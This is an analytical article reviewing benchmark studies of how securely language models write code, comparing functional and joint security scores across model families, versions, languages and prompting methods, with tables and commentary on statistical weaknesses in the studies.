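*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on writing back ends, the programs that store data and answer requests for websites and apps. Back ends suit a security test because they take input from strangers. The 392 tasks combine 28 kinds of application with 14 frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build such servers. The researchers ran each finished server, tested whether it worked and then attacked it.

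The strongest coder, OpenAI's o1, solved 62% of the tasks. When the prompt didn't mention security, the attacks succeeded on average against about half of each model's correct programs. LogicStar, one of the benchmark's makers, sells bug-fixing software and offers it to readers in *Introducing BaxBench* (2025).

### One missed attack is enough to fail

*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 307 tasks described only in plain English, with no starter code. Each task has several functional tests and several security tests, and a program counts towards the joint score only if it passes all of them. Because a program can block an attack in many ways, the researchers had an AI model, GPT-5 nano, read a record of what each program did and decide whether the attack had worked. On 307 cases, its verdicts matched the researchers' own about as well as those of two stronger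 models did.

These are the results for Python, with one attempt per task. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Functional score | Joint score | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | 38.6% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.9% | 10.2% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.3% | 8.7% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 8.4% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 29.5% | 7.2% | 76% |
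| Codestral 22B | 27.5% | 4.5% | 84% |
| Qwen3 14B | 27.4% | 5.6% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.3% | 6.9% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.5% | 5.1% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8% | 6.5% | 63% |

In Python, GPT-5 wrote the most working programs and the most that were also secure. In JavaScript, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more working programs than GPT-5 (24.3% against 20.0%) but fewer that were also secure (7.0% against 8.0%).

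The scores are low partly because a model gets credit for a task only if it passes every test. GPT-5 passed 73% of the individual security tests in Python, but passed every security test on only 35% of tasks. The functional scores probably also understate how well the models can program. Patir and colleagues found that 14 of the 15 functional failures they examined came from output in the wrong form, such as a command-line tool where the test expected a web service. The plain-English descriptions had not specified such details.

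A user could infer little about the security of a GPT-5 program from the fact that it worked. Of the model's working programs, 38% passed every security test, compared with 35% of all its programs.

GPT-5 had a larger proportional drop in an earlier version of the benchmark, which covered 287 tasks and 21 models. *DUALGUAGE* (Pathak, 2025) reports that GPT-5's score at medium effort fell from 45.42% to 5.99% once the security tests applied, which implies that 87% of its working programs were insecure, against 62% in the later version. Its pass rate on individual functional tests was almost the same in both versions, at 72% and 73%, but its pass rate on security tests rose from 49% to 73%. The team changed the tasks, the tests and the AI judge between versions. GPT-5 had the best joint score in both, so its lead is better established than the size of its drop.

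### Why the best coders lead on the joint score

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they put the models in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives correlations calculated from four sets of published scores. The last row comes from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026), which covers 21 pairings of a model with a harness, the software that lets the model work as a coding agent by giving it tools and files. Endor Labs sells security software for such agents.

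| Results | Compared | Functional and joint score | Functional score and conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vero and colleagues | 10 models | 0.92 | −0.78 |
| Patir and colleagues, Python | 10 models | 0.81 | −0.41 |
| Pathak | 10 models | 0.53 | −0.37 |
| Endor Labs | 21 pairings | 0.63 | 0.06 |

The first column of correlations looks like good news, but it is almost bound to be positive. With one attempt per task,

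$$\text{joint score} = \text{functional score} \times (1 - \text{conditional vulnerability rate})$$

A model that solves 20% of tasks cannot have a joint score above 20%. A model that solves twice as many tasks as another will have the higher joint score unless the secure share of its working code is less than half as large. The Endor Labs results show this effect, with a correlation of 0.63 between functional and joint scores even though coding skill had no relation to the vulnerability rate.

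The second column is better evidence of whether skill makes code safer. With only ten models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.65 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The BaxBench correlation is stronger than that, and the models that coded better produced working servers that were harder to attack. They did so even though they also solved harder tasks, which could have raised their vulnerability rate.

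The DualGauge result does not pass it and depends heavily on Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved the fewest tasks but had the second-lowest vulnerability rate. Without Haiku, the correlation would be about −0.8. There is no good reason to leave Haiku out, but a correlation that one model can change so much deserves little weight.

In the Endor Labs results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best functional score, 84.9%, when both ran in the Cursor harness. But GPT-5.5's joint score for function and security was 24.0%, more than twice Claude's 11.2%, a difference that someone comparing only functional scores would miss.

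None of the four sets of results shows a clear rise in the vulnerability rate as coding skill increases, although the trade-off view predicts one.

Measuring skill and security on separate tasks removes the built-in link between the two scores. Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, did this with 20 models, using HumanEval for skill and their own benchmark, CoV-Eval, for security. Their results give a correlation of 0.59 between HumanEval scores and the share of secure answers. The link is loose, though, as Qwen1.5 7B had the highest share of secure answers, 79%, but solved only 28% of HumanEval. Mou and colleagues did not test whether the CoV-Eval programs worked, so some of the secure answers may have been code that did nothing useful.

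### Tests from security companies

For the Weather Report study of July 2026, Ilya Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the existing benchmarks SusVibes and Meta's CyberSecEval. Functional scores ranged from 83% to 95%, and joint scores probably ranged from 24% to 36%.

According to Lagonsin, the model with the most correct code in one of the tests came last on security. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because with four models and no relation between skill and security, the best coding model would still come last one time in four. According to Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, the company initiated and funded the study but left the design, analysis and conclusions to The Weather Report.

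Veracode, which sells a code scanner, uses it to run its own series of tests. Each of the 80 tasks is a function with a missing part and a comment describing what that part should do. The tasks cover four weaknesses in four programming languages, with five tasks for each combination. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives a mean pass rate of 56% for the eleven models in its summer round. The mean was 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

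| Model, summer 2026 | Security pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 50% |

These rates cannot show whether models that code better also write safer code, because Veracode checked only whether the code compiled, which nearly all of it did, and not whether it worked. The company reviewed a small sample by hand and found it extremely rare for code to be secure only because it failed to do its task.

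The mean of about 55% also depends heavily on which four weaknesses are tested. With a different four, Veracode's "ceiling" could have been at 30% or 80%. Across all the models that Veracode has tested, the pass rate is 83% for SQL injection, where an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, and 87% for weak encryption. It is 15% for cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text runs as code in other people's browsers, and 12% for log injection, which lets anyone forge a log entry. Each weakness has 20 tasks, so a model that always handled the first two and never the others would score exactly 50%. Six of the eleven models scored between 50% and 53%.

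Veracode attributes the two low rates to an architectural limitation. Its tasks give the model a single function, which isn't enough to determine whether a variable holds text from a user. This is a fair point about the tasks, and it means some of the failures may be weaknesses no outsider could exploit. It is less convincing as a limit on the models. GPT-5.5's 68% is about 54 of 80 tasks, so even if it got every SQL and encryption task right, it must have written secure code for at least 14 of the other 40.

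### The newest models

*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) compares Endor Labs' results for two models from autumn 2026 with those for three slightly older ones. Each model worked as an agent inside real projects and was told to follow security best practices, so these are not results for a plain prompt. The vulnerability rates are calculated from Haynes's figures.

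| Model | Functional score | Joint score | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 68% |

Haynes points out that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same share of working code that was secure, even though they come from different companies and ran in different harnesses. He suggests that this reflects the difficulty of the problem more than a fault in either model. Similarly, Opus 5's working code was about as likely to be secure as Fable 5.1's, even though Opus 5 solved far fewer tasks.

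Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 only when fixes recalled from training are excluded. The tasks come from real security fixes, which are public and may have been in a model's training data. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Opus 5 has the better joint score, 46.4% to 41.3%, when recalled fixes count. When they are excluded, as in Endor Labs' ranking, Fable 5.1 leads by 37.4% to 32.4%. Scores from a single run are also uncertain by two or three percentage points, according to Endor Labs' *Agent Security League*.

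As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public secure-coding results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

### Models specialised for code

Veracode found practically no difference in code security between models trained mainly on programming, which had a mean pass rate of 51%, and general-purpose models, which had 52%. Both figures are below the summer mean of 56%, so they must include many older models. The models also differ in size, age and maker, and any of these differences could hide an effect of specialisation.

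Mou and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison, because their 20 models include three general-purpose ones and code-specialised counterparts from the same company. They started with 54 unfinished programs that Pearce and colleagues had used to test Copilot, and had GPT-4o produce 270 more complex variants. The models completed these programs and, in a second task, repaired vulnerable ones.

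| General-purpose model and its code-specialised relative | Secure completions | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B | 56.2%, 68.2% | 43.0%, 39.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, Code Llama 13B | 62.3%, 66.7% | 46.1%, 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 68.2%, 75.3% | 45.1%, 51.6% |

The code-specialised model completed programs more securely in all three pairs, but in two of them it was worse at repairs.

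Mou and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B further and found that the kind of code used affected how secure its completions were. After training on CodeAlpaca, a set of ordinary programming examples, the model's HumanEval score rose from 14.5% to 20.3%, but its secure completions on the 270 harder programs fell from 58.9% to 49.6%. After training on code they had screened for vulnerabilities, secure completions rose to 76.3%.

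The second result is less impressive than it looks. Mou and colleagues used their own AI judge, VC-Judge, both to screen the training code and to score the trained model. VC-Judge's ratings match those of human experts on only about three programs in four, so the model may partly have learned to write code that VC-Judge rates highly. On tasks from Meta's CyberSecEval, training on the screened code raised the security score only from 23.4% to 26.3%, while training on ordinary CodeAlpaca raised it to 29.1%. This contradicts the result on their own benchmark.

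The DualGauge results also show no clear advantage for specialised coding models. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, and Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 solved almost the same share of the Python tasks, but a larger share of Gemma's working programs was secure. Patir and colleagues also compared coding models with general-purpose ones from the same families and found that specialisation did not reliably improve the joint score. Training on more code seems able to help or harm security, depending on the code, and the label "coding model" seems to be a poor guide for buyers.

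### Recognising secure code and writing it

A model might write insecure code because it can't tell secure code from insecure code, or because it doesn't use what it knows. *TOSSS* (Damie, Ertan and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether models can tell the two apart. Fourteen models were shown functions from real software before and after a security fix and asked to choose one version. Each model judged 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java. Guessing would score about 0.5.

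Scores ranged from 0.48, for Mistral Large, to 0.89, for Kimi K2.5 when the prompt asked for the more secure version. Without that hint, GPT-5.4 scored 0.866 in C and C++, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.864. The hint added only 0.02 or 0.03 on average, so most models that could recognise the secure version already preferred it. The two coding models, Codestral and Qwen3 Coder Next, were among the bottom four without the hint, although Codestral beat Mistral's own general-purpose model.

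A forced choice avoids a flaw in simpler tests of recognition. Mou and colleagues asked models whether each of 531 programs was vulnerable, and 477 were. They concluded that nearly all the models did well, and two, Qwen1.5 14B and ChatGLM3 6B, identified every vulnerable program. But those two models' published scores are exactly what a model would get by answering "vulnerable" every time.

TOSSS also has weaknesses. The fixes are public, so a model may have memorized some of them. In the example Damie and colleagues give, the fixed version adds one check to the original, and a model could do well on such pairs by always choosing the more cautious-looking code.

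Damie and colleagues argue that a model which can't recognise secure code is unlikely to write it. Recognising it is not enough, though. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed by only 0.002 in recognising secure code, yet in the Endor Labs tests about 65% of GPT-5.4's working patches were insecure, against 86% of Claude's. The comparison is rough, because each model ran in its own company's harness and the tasks were in Python, but the difference in recognition is far too small to explain the gap in insecure patches.

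The failures also suggest that models contain more security knowledge than their code reflects. Patir and colleagues examined ten programs that had mishandled malicious input. Nine contained a check, such as a list of forbidden words, but the check missed the attack used in the test. Lagonsin writes that in the Weather Report study, several models' planning notes included the right defence, but their code left it out.

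If unused knowledge is part of the problem, making a model work through the possible attacks first should help. Kabanov tested this by requiring a threat model, a written list of what could go wrong, before any code. The share of answers that were both working and secure rose to between 43% and 49%. Adding a security review of the finished code raised it to between 47% and 56%. The extra steps made the code four to five times as expensive to produce.

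## Whether newer versions and closed models write safer code

Newer models generally write safer code than the versions they replaced, although a single upgrade can make security worse. Closed models have no general advantage over open-weight ones. Most of the evidence comes from two studies that compared successive releases within model families on CWEval. Their conclusions partly conflict, mainly because they chose different models and emphasized different numbers.

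### Following families from release to release

Cannavale and colleagues tested four versions each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and Meta's open-weight Llama. The versions date from April 2024 to December 2025. The 12 models each wrote ten programs per task, for 14,280 in total.

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested three versions of the main ("flagship") model in each of seven families, plus the smaller, cheaper "compact" models that some of the companies offer. OpenAI's and Google's families are closed, while those from Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax are open-weight. Each of the 32 models wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800 programs. The team left out Claude and Llama because the earlier study had covered them.

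Both teams asked whether the functionality-security gap shrank from version to version. Comparing averages can mislead here, because nearly every model fails certain tasks and hardly any model fails certain others, so luck on a few tasks could move the average. Both teams therefore used a regression, a calculation that estimates how much the gap changes when the version changes.

Cannavale and colleagues gave each task its own baseline and estimated how much each later version differed from the first in its family. Santos de Moura and colleagues calculated a gap for each model on each task and compared versions across the same 119 tasks. When they estimated how much chance could have affected the result, they accounted for the fact that GPT-5 often writes insecure code on the same tasks as GPT-4o.

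Each regression produces a coefficient, which in these data matches the later version's average gap minus the first version's. For OpenAI's flagships, the gap fell from 0.30 to 0.13, giving a coefficient of −0.175. Each coefficient has a p-value, the probability of seeing a change at least that large if nothing had really changed. Both teams call a change significant when that probability is below 5%.

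### "Smarter, but not safer"

These are the main results for the three families that Cannavale and colleagues followed, with ten attempts per task (k = 10).

| Family | Joint score of the newest model, k = 10 | Gap of the newest model, k = 10 | Change in the gap since the first version (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 81.5% | 10.0% | −0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet | 75% | 17.7% | −0.129 |
| Llama | about 64% | 25.2% | −0.019 (not significant) |

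Their summary of the findings, "smarter, but not safer", is almost the opposite of what their data show for GPT and Claude, two of the three families. Both became safer while hardly becoming smarter. The two families' functional scores had levelled off at 90% to 95%, leaving little room to improve, and the gap shrank, so more of the tasks must have secure solutions. Only Llama fits "not safer", and its functional score rose just slightly, from 86.5% to roughly 90%.

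The scores level off partly because a model needs only one working program in ten attempts to pass. A model that already meets this standard can still get much better at writing a working program on its first attempt.

Cannavale and colleagues also describe the improvement in closed models as marginal. In the text, they write that the gap narrowed by about 0.05, but their table gives 0.216 for GPT-5.2 and 0.129 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The smaller figure fits a single step, such as the one from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o (0.047), or very roughly the average step, but not the whole series. According to figures that Santos de Moura and colleagues cite from the same study, GPT's gap on a single attempt fell from 0.360 to 0.144, which matches the 0.216 in the table. GPT-5.2 was 60% less likely than GPT-4 Turbo to give an answer that worked but was insecure.

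That is a large change, though it leaves about one answer in seven working but open to attack.

### More families, more attempts

The table shows Santos de Moura and colleagues' results as changes in percentage points, which are easier to compare. Each figure is a flagship's gap minus the gap for the first flagship in its family. Asterisks mark significant changes.

| Family | Middle version, k = 1 | Newest version, k = 1 | Middle version, k = 50 | Newest version, k = 50 |
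|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −20.5* | −17.5* | −18.1* | −14.8* |
| Google | −6.5* | −2.7 | −11.4* | −10.7* |
| DeepSeek | −1.1 | −9.4* | −11.4* | −16.0* |
| MiniMax | +1.0 | −5.6* | −0.2 | −8.5* |
| Qwen | +0.5 | −5.0* | +7.4* | −3.3 |
| Z.ai | −1.4 | −4.6* | +4.2* | −7.7* |
| Moonshot | +0.5 | −3.7* | +3.6* | not significant |

Every model family had significantly narrowed its gap for at least one of the two values of k by its newest version, but none had closed it. At k = 1, the remaining gaps range from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

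Each family has two chances to pass, because it needs to succeed only "for at least one value of k", and there are 14 comparisons between a newest and a first version. If the threshold is tightened to account for this (a p-value below about 0.0036), OpenAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax still pass, but Google, Qwen and Moonshot do not. This correction is strict, but it shows that the evidence is much stronger for some families than for others.

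At k = 1, the newest flagship in each of the seven families had a smaller gap than the first one and, as Santos de Moura and colleagues report, a higher joint score. Together, these results mean that the conditional vulnerability rate, the share of working programs that are insecure, fell in every family. The strong version of the joint-progress view predicts this pattern, which is the opposite of a trade-off. Some of the falls are small, but a fall in all seven families is unlikely to be due to chance.

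Part of the improvement may come from memorisation. CWEval is older than most of the models in the comparison, so its tasks may have been in their training data. Santos de Moura and colleagues reply that memorisation cannot explain the mistakes that newer models still make. That is true, but it could still explain the improvements.

Upgrades did not always help. With fifty attempts per task, the middle versions of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot had significantly wider gaps than the first versions, which suggests that the middle versions no longer produced any secure solution for some tasks. Qwen's middle version, the code-specialised Qwen 3 Coder, was clearly the least secure Qwen flagship on six of the 16 weaknesses with the highest rates. The next version recovered on all six. Comparing only the oldest and newest models, or looking only at single attempts, would not have shown this decline.

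Veracode's scanner-based tests show less improvement. In *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, the company reports that the security pass rate has risen only slightly since 2023 and has been flat across recent model generations. But half of Veracode's tasks concern log injection and cross-site scripting. Models in every family have hardly improved at avoiding log injection on CWEval either, so a test that bases a quarter of its score on log injection will show less progress.

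### Chat products from 2023 to 2025

Elgedawy, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Ocassionally Secure*, tested chat products such as ChatGPT instead of querying the underlying models directly. A researcher played a developer who needed working Python code, asked for corrections until each program ran, and then checked that it met a list of requirements. The first round covered 61 programs from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard and Gemini. The programs often had problems with checking input and storing secret keys.

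According to a summary by Santos de Moura and colleagues, an extended version of the study covers 450 samples from nine platforms in the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, collected in three rounds between November 2023 and March 2025. All the samples came from the same nine tasks for an online shop, and the team looked for vulnerabilities with CodeQL and by hand. By the last round, every platform could produce working code for every task once the researchers had asked for revisions, but the number of vulnerabilities had not fallen consistently.

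The researchers kept asking until the code ran, so a weak model could not look safe just by failing to finish. This is a strength of the study, but in the first round a program only had to run without errors to count as working, and counting vulnerabilities without adjusting for length penalizes longer programs. The companies also change the software around the model, so nobody can tell whether a better or worse result came from the model itself.

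The dates may explain much of the apparent conflict with CWEval. Elgedawy and colleagues stopped collecting data in March 2025, a month before GPT-4.1 came out. In the data from Cannavale and colleagues, GPT's gap had narrowed by only 4.7 points by November 2024, but with GPT-4.1 in April 2025 it was 14.4 points below its starting level.

### Closed and open-weight models

The case for closed models rests on Cannavale and colleagues' finding that code security improved in GPT and Claude but not in Llama. They took this as a sign that security was stagnating in open-weight models, but warned that the result might not apply to other families such as DeepSeek.

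Timing accounts for part of the contrast. Meta released the last Llama model in the study, Llama 4 Scout, in April 2025, while the last Claude and GPT models came out in September and December of that year. Llama's gap had narrowed by 1.9 points with Llama 4 Scout, which could be chance. Claude had not improved much more by then. Its gap had narrowed by 5.9 points with Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025, and more than half of its total improvement came with the next version. Timing explains less of the difference between Llama and GPT, because GPT-4.1 also came out in April 2025, and GPT's gap had already narrowed by 14.4 points with that model.

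The last Llama tested, Scout, was also not the strongest of its generation. The team chose it because the larger Behemoth was too big for their computers and Maverick was not available when they ran the tests. They also turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning, so it did not run at full strength.

Llama was not typical of the open-weight families, as the other five all narrowed their gaps significantly by their newest versions. Among the newest flagships, GPT-5.6 Sol has the narrowest gap and Gemini 3.1 Pro has the widest. Both are closed models, and every open-weight flagship falls between them. Gemini's gap of 0.28 is close to the 0.296 of Llama 4 Scout, an older model.

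Open-weight models did better in the most recent update. From the middle version to the newest, the k = 1 gap narrowed by 3 to 8 points in all five open-weight families, while it widened by 3 points at OpenAI and nearly 4 at Google. Santos de Moura and colleagues did not test this change separately, so the widening may be noise, but it does not suggest that closed models are pulling ahead.

OpenAI's drop of 17.5 points is still the largest, but it took 26 months, starting from GPT-4o in May 2024, when none of the open-weight models in the study existed. MiniMax released its three versions within six months. The sizes of the drops therefore don't show which company improves fastest.

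Averages can hide differences between weaknesses, so it helps to look at a few individually. Path traversal lets an attacker use a file name such as `../../passwords` to reach files outside the intended folder. In XPath injection, an attacker's text becomes part of a query on an XML document. The table combines both studies and covers only families for which they describe a clear result.

| Weakness | Closed families | Open-weight families |
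|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Much reduced in OpenAI, Google and Claude | Much reduced in DeepSeek and MiniMax; still high in Qwen, Z.ai, Moonshot and Llama |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Much reduced in OpenAI and Claude; still high in Google | Much reduced in DeepSeek; still high in Qwen, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and Llama |
| XPath injection (CWE-643) | Rare in OpenAI; still high in Google and Claude | Rare in Moonshot, Z.ai and Llama; still high in DeepSeek |
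| Signature checking (CWE-347) | Improved in OpenAI and Google | No comparable improvement |

Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that only signature checking separates closed from open-weight models. This is strictly correct, since results on each of the other three weaknesses were mixed within at least one group. But closed families did better on cross-site scripting, where all three improved a lot compared with two of six open-weight families, and on path traversal, where two of three did compared with one of six. A buyer worried mainly about those two weaknesses would have some reason to start with a closed model, though DeepSeek's flagship did well on both.

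In the signature task, a program receives a signed token, similar to a digital entry pass, and has to check that the signature is genuine. The insecure programs check it with the secret key, but they accept any of a group of related signing methods when they should accept only the expected one. The flaw appeared in 73% of working programs in Go, 71% in C and 4% in Python. Because this exception depends so much on the language, and the benchmark has few tasks per weakness, it is weak evidence for preferring closed models in general.

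Compression may have put the open-weight models at a disadvantage. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran most of them in compressed versions published by the models' makers. These versions store each weight with less precision to save memory. The researchers cite evidence that compression leaves functional scores about the same, but it is less clear whether it also leaves security unchanged.

### Cheaper models from the same company

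Companies charge less for compact models such as Gemini Flash or GPT-5 mini, and developers can run some open-weight ones on their own machines. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared each of 11 compact models with the flagship of its generation. Six had a significantly wider gap than their flagship for at least one value of k, four showed no clear difference, and one had a narrower gap.

The exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap at k = 1 was 4.8 points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Flash is also six months newer, so the narrower gap may be due more to Google's progress between February and August 2026 than to any advantage of small models.

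Compact models have mostly been catching up. With fifty attempts, the first compact models from Google, OpenAI and Qwen all had significantly wider gaps than their flagships, but among the newest ones only OpenAI's still does. For Qwen 3.5, the difference was half a point or less, although the flagship has 397 billion weights and the compact model 27 billion. (The flagship uses only 17 billion of them at a time, so the two are closer in working size than they look.)

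OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were about equally secure, but the next compact model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a gap 6.3 points wider than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Luna was also less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses with the highest rates. A developer who switched from GPT-5 mini to Luna would have got less secure code, and couldn't have known this from the name or version number.

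Functional tests may not reveal a difference in security either. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote nearly as many working programs as the much larger V4 Pro, but fewer of them were secure. Comparing only the gap between working and secure programs can also hide a difference. Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash had about the same gap as the company's flagship, but only because it wrote fewer working programs and fewer secure ones.

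Model size alone does not explain much. DeepSeek V3 and V3.2 are the same size, but V3.2's gap at k = 50 was 11.4 points narrower. In *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, Veracode also found no significant advantage for larger models.

### Mistakes that persist

In both studies, code from newer model versions was still vulnerable to log injection. Cannavale and colleagues found the flaw in every working program that their 12 models wrote for the logging tasks. In the larger comparison, the rate stayed near 100% for every model family, every version and both model sizes.

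HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) is nearly as common, and its cause is almost the same. A web server answers a request with headers, which are short lines of information about the answer, followed by the page itself. If a program puts a user's text into a header without removing line breaks, the user can end that header early and add others, or even write the page that comes after them. Santos de Moura and colleagues noticed that the models' insecure programs often check the header's type carefully but then insert its value unchanged.

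Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because more than half of GPT-5's working programs for the header tasks were secure, although GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain. One company's training methods don't explain the mistake either, because model families from nine companies make it. The models most likely learned it from the code they were all trained on, where programmers usually write text to logs and headers without cleaning it first.

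Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest that companies add both flaws to the training data for methods such as SafeCoder, which they say preserve functionality. In Peng and colleagues' tests on CWEval, however, SafeCoder halved the number of working programs that Code Llama wrote.

Other weaknesses have become less common without any one company standing out. Server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chose, declined in every model family that Santos de Moura and colleagues followed, in both flagship and compact models.

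### Mistakes that return

An average can improve while a particular weakness gets worse. The clearest case is the out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), where a C program reads memory it should not. The table shows the share of working programs with this flaw, based on data from Cannavale and colleagues.

| Family | First version | Second | Third | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
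| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Santos de Moura and colleagues found the same reversal in OpenAI's models, which went from no insecure programs with GPT-4o to some with the newest versions. Of the seven model families they studied, only OpenAI's ended up worse than it started on this weakness. Several open-weight families got worse in the middle version and then recovered.

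The exact percentages in the table are somewhat suspect. Of the 144 rates that Cannavale and colleagues report for individual weaknesses, 128 are exactly 0% or 100%, which is strange for a benchmark in several programming languages, given how much the risk varies between languages in the larger study. Cannavale and colleagues also give two different rates for path traversal in GPT-5.2, 18% in the text and 0% in the chart. The direction of the change in out-of-bounds reads is still credible, because a second team found it independently in GPT.

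The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek also became worse at preventing uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400), in which an attacker ties up a program with a carefully chosen input. This is because they treat a user's search words as a regular expression, as already described. For example, the expression `(a+)+$` looks for text that ends in one or more groups of the letter "a". If an attacker runs it on thirty a's followed by an exclamation mark, there is no match, but the matching software built into Python or JavaScript has to try the possible ways to divide the a's into groups before it can rule one out. There are more than 500 million ways to divide thirty letters, and each further letter doubles the number.

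An ordinary text search would have finished at once. A regular expression search is more powerful, and users might well want it, which is probably why more capable models offer it. Cannavale and colleagues do not comment on this mistake, but their chart shows a similar rise in a closely related weakness, regular expressions that take too long to run (CWE-1333). The rate is 0% for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, 64% for GPT-4.1 and 75% for GPT-5.2, but 0% for every Claude and Llama model.

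Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's newest flagship, produces two weaknesses more often than its predecessor, which had nearly eliminated them. The first is integer overflow (CWE-190), where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it and wraps round to a wrong value. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate of integer overflow among the newest models. The second is eval injection (CWE-95), where a program runs a user's text as code. Almost every working program that DeepSeek's newest models wrote to load data from an untrusted source (CWE-502) was insecure.

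These setbacks are some of the best evidence for a narrow form of the trade-off view, in which added skill brings particular new mistakes. They do not support the general version, because they happened in model families whose working code became safer overall. Several of them also rest on one or two tasks. Still, a model that is safer on average could be less safe for a company whose product depends on C code or on user-supplied search patterns. The company would find this out only by rerunning its own security tests after every change of model, as Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend.

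### When the library makes the choice

Cannavale and colleagues found that the gap developed similarly in all five programming languages and concluded that language was not a main factor. Santos de Moura and colleagues agree about the overall trend but found very large differences between languages when they examined one weakness at a time. C had the highest conditional vulnerability rate in 27 of their 32 models, excluding a separate set of C tasks on memory safety. C also improved least in four of the seven families.

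The reason is often the tools each language provides. To prevent cross-site scripting, a program must convert special characters in a user's text before putting it on a web page. Python and Go programs can do this with a single call, but in C the model has to write the conversion itself, and it usually doesn't. Every working C program that Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote in tests for this weakness was insecure, although Google's compact models had nearly eliminated the flaw in Python and Go.

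The signature task works the same way. Python's library requires the programmer to name the signing method when decoding a token, so nearly every Python program names one. The libraries for the other languages apparently make this optional, and most models left it out.

The starting code in the prompt also affects security. One task asks for a program that reads YAML, a text format for settings and other data. Some YAML loaders run commands hidden in the file. The Python prompt imports an unsafe loader, and about 80% of the working Python programs for this weakness were insecure, mostly because the models used that loader. One program in five called the safe function instead, and all of those were secure. In JavaScript, where the models used a loader that is safe by default, no working program had the flaw.

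Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models take the shortest path that the language or the prompt offers. They advise developers to put safe functions into the prompt, and library authors to make the safe option the default. The advice is sensible and easy to follow, but the evidence for it so far comes from comparing languages, which differ in many other ways. The team did not replace the unsafe loader in the Python prompt and run the same models again.

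## Whether step-by-step prompting makes code safer

Telling a model to think step by step does little for the security of its code if the prompt already asks for secure code. Prompts that explain how to avoid particular weaknesses have worked much better, and so has asking the model to review its own program and fix the problems it finds. Results on "chain-of-thought" prompting look more contradictory than they are because researchers have used the name for prompts with very different amounts of security advice.

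### Several prompts with one name

For the logging function, a plain prompt might be "Write a Python function that adds a user's message to a log file." The table shows what each form of chain-of-thought prompting would add to it. The wording is invented but follows prompts that researchers have used.

| Form | What the user adds | Security content |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step phrase | "Let's think step by step." | None |
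| Worked examples | A few other coding tasks, each with written steps and finished code | None, unless the examples show secure code |
| Series of prompts | After the model answers: "How could a user's message damage the log?" Then: "Change the function to prevent that." | Points towards the attack |
| Steps that name weaknesses | "Work out what the function must do. List its security requirements, including protection against log injection (CWE-117). Write the code, then check each line." | Names the flaw |
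| Steps with remedies | The same steps, plus "Remove line breaks from user text before writing it to the log." | Gives the fix |

Given only the step-by-step phrase, a model might plan to open the file, format the line and write it. That plan is correct, but it wouldn't prevent a forged entry. The prompt that includes the remedy almost gives the model the missing line of code, and would probably work as well without the steps.

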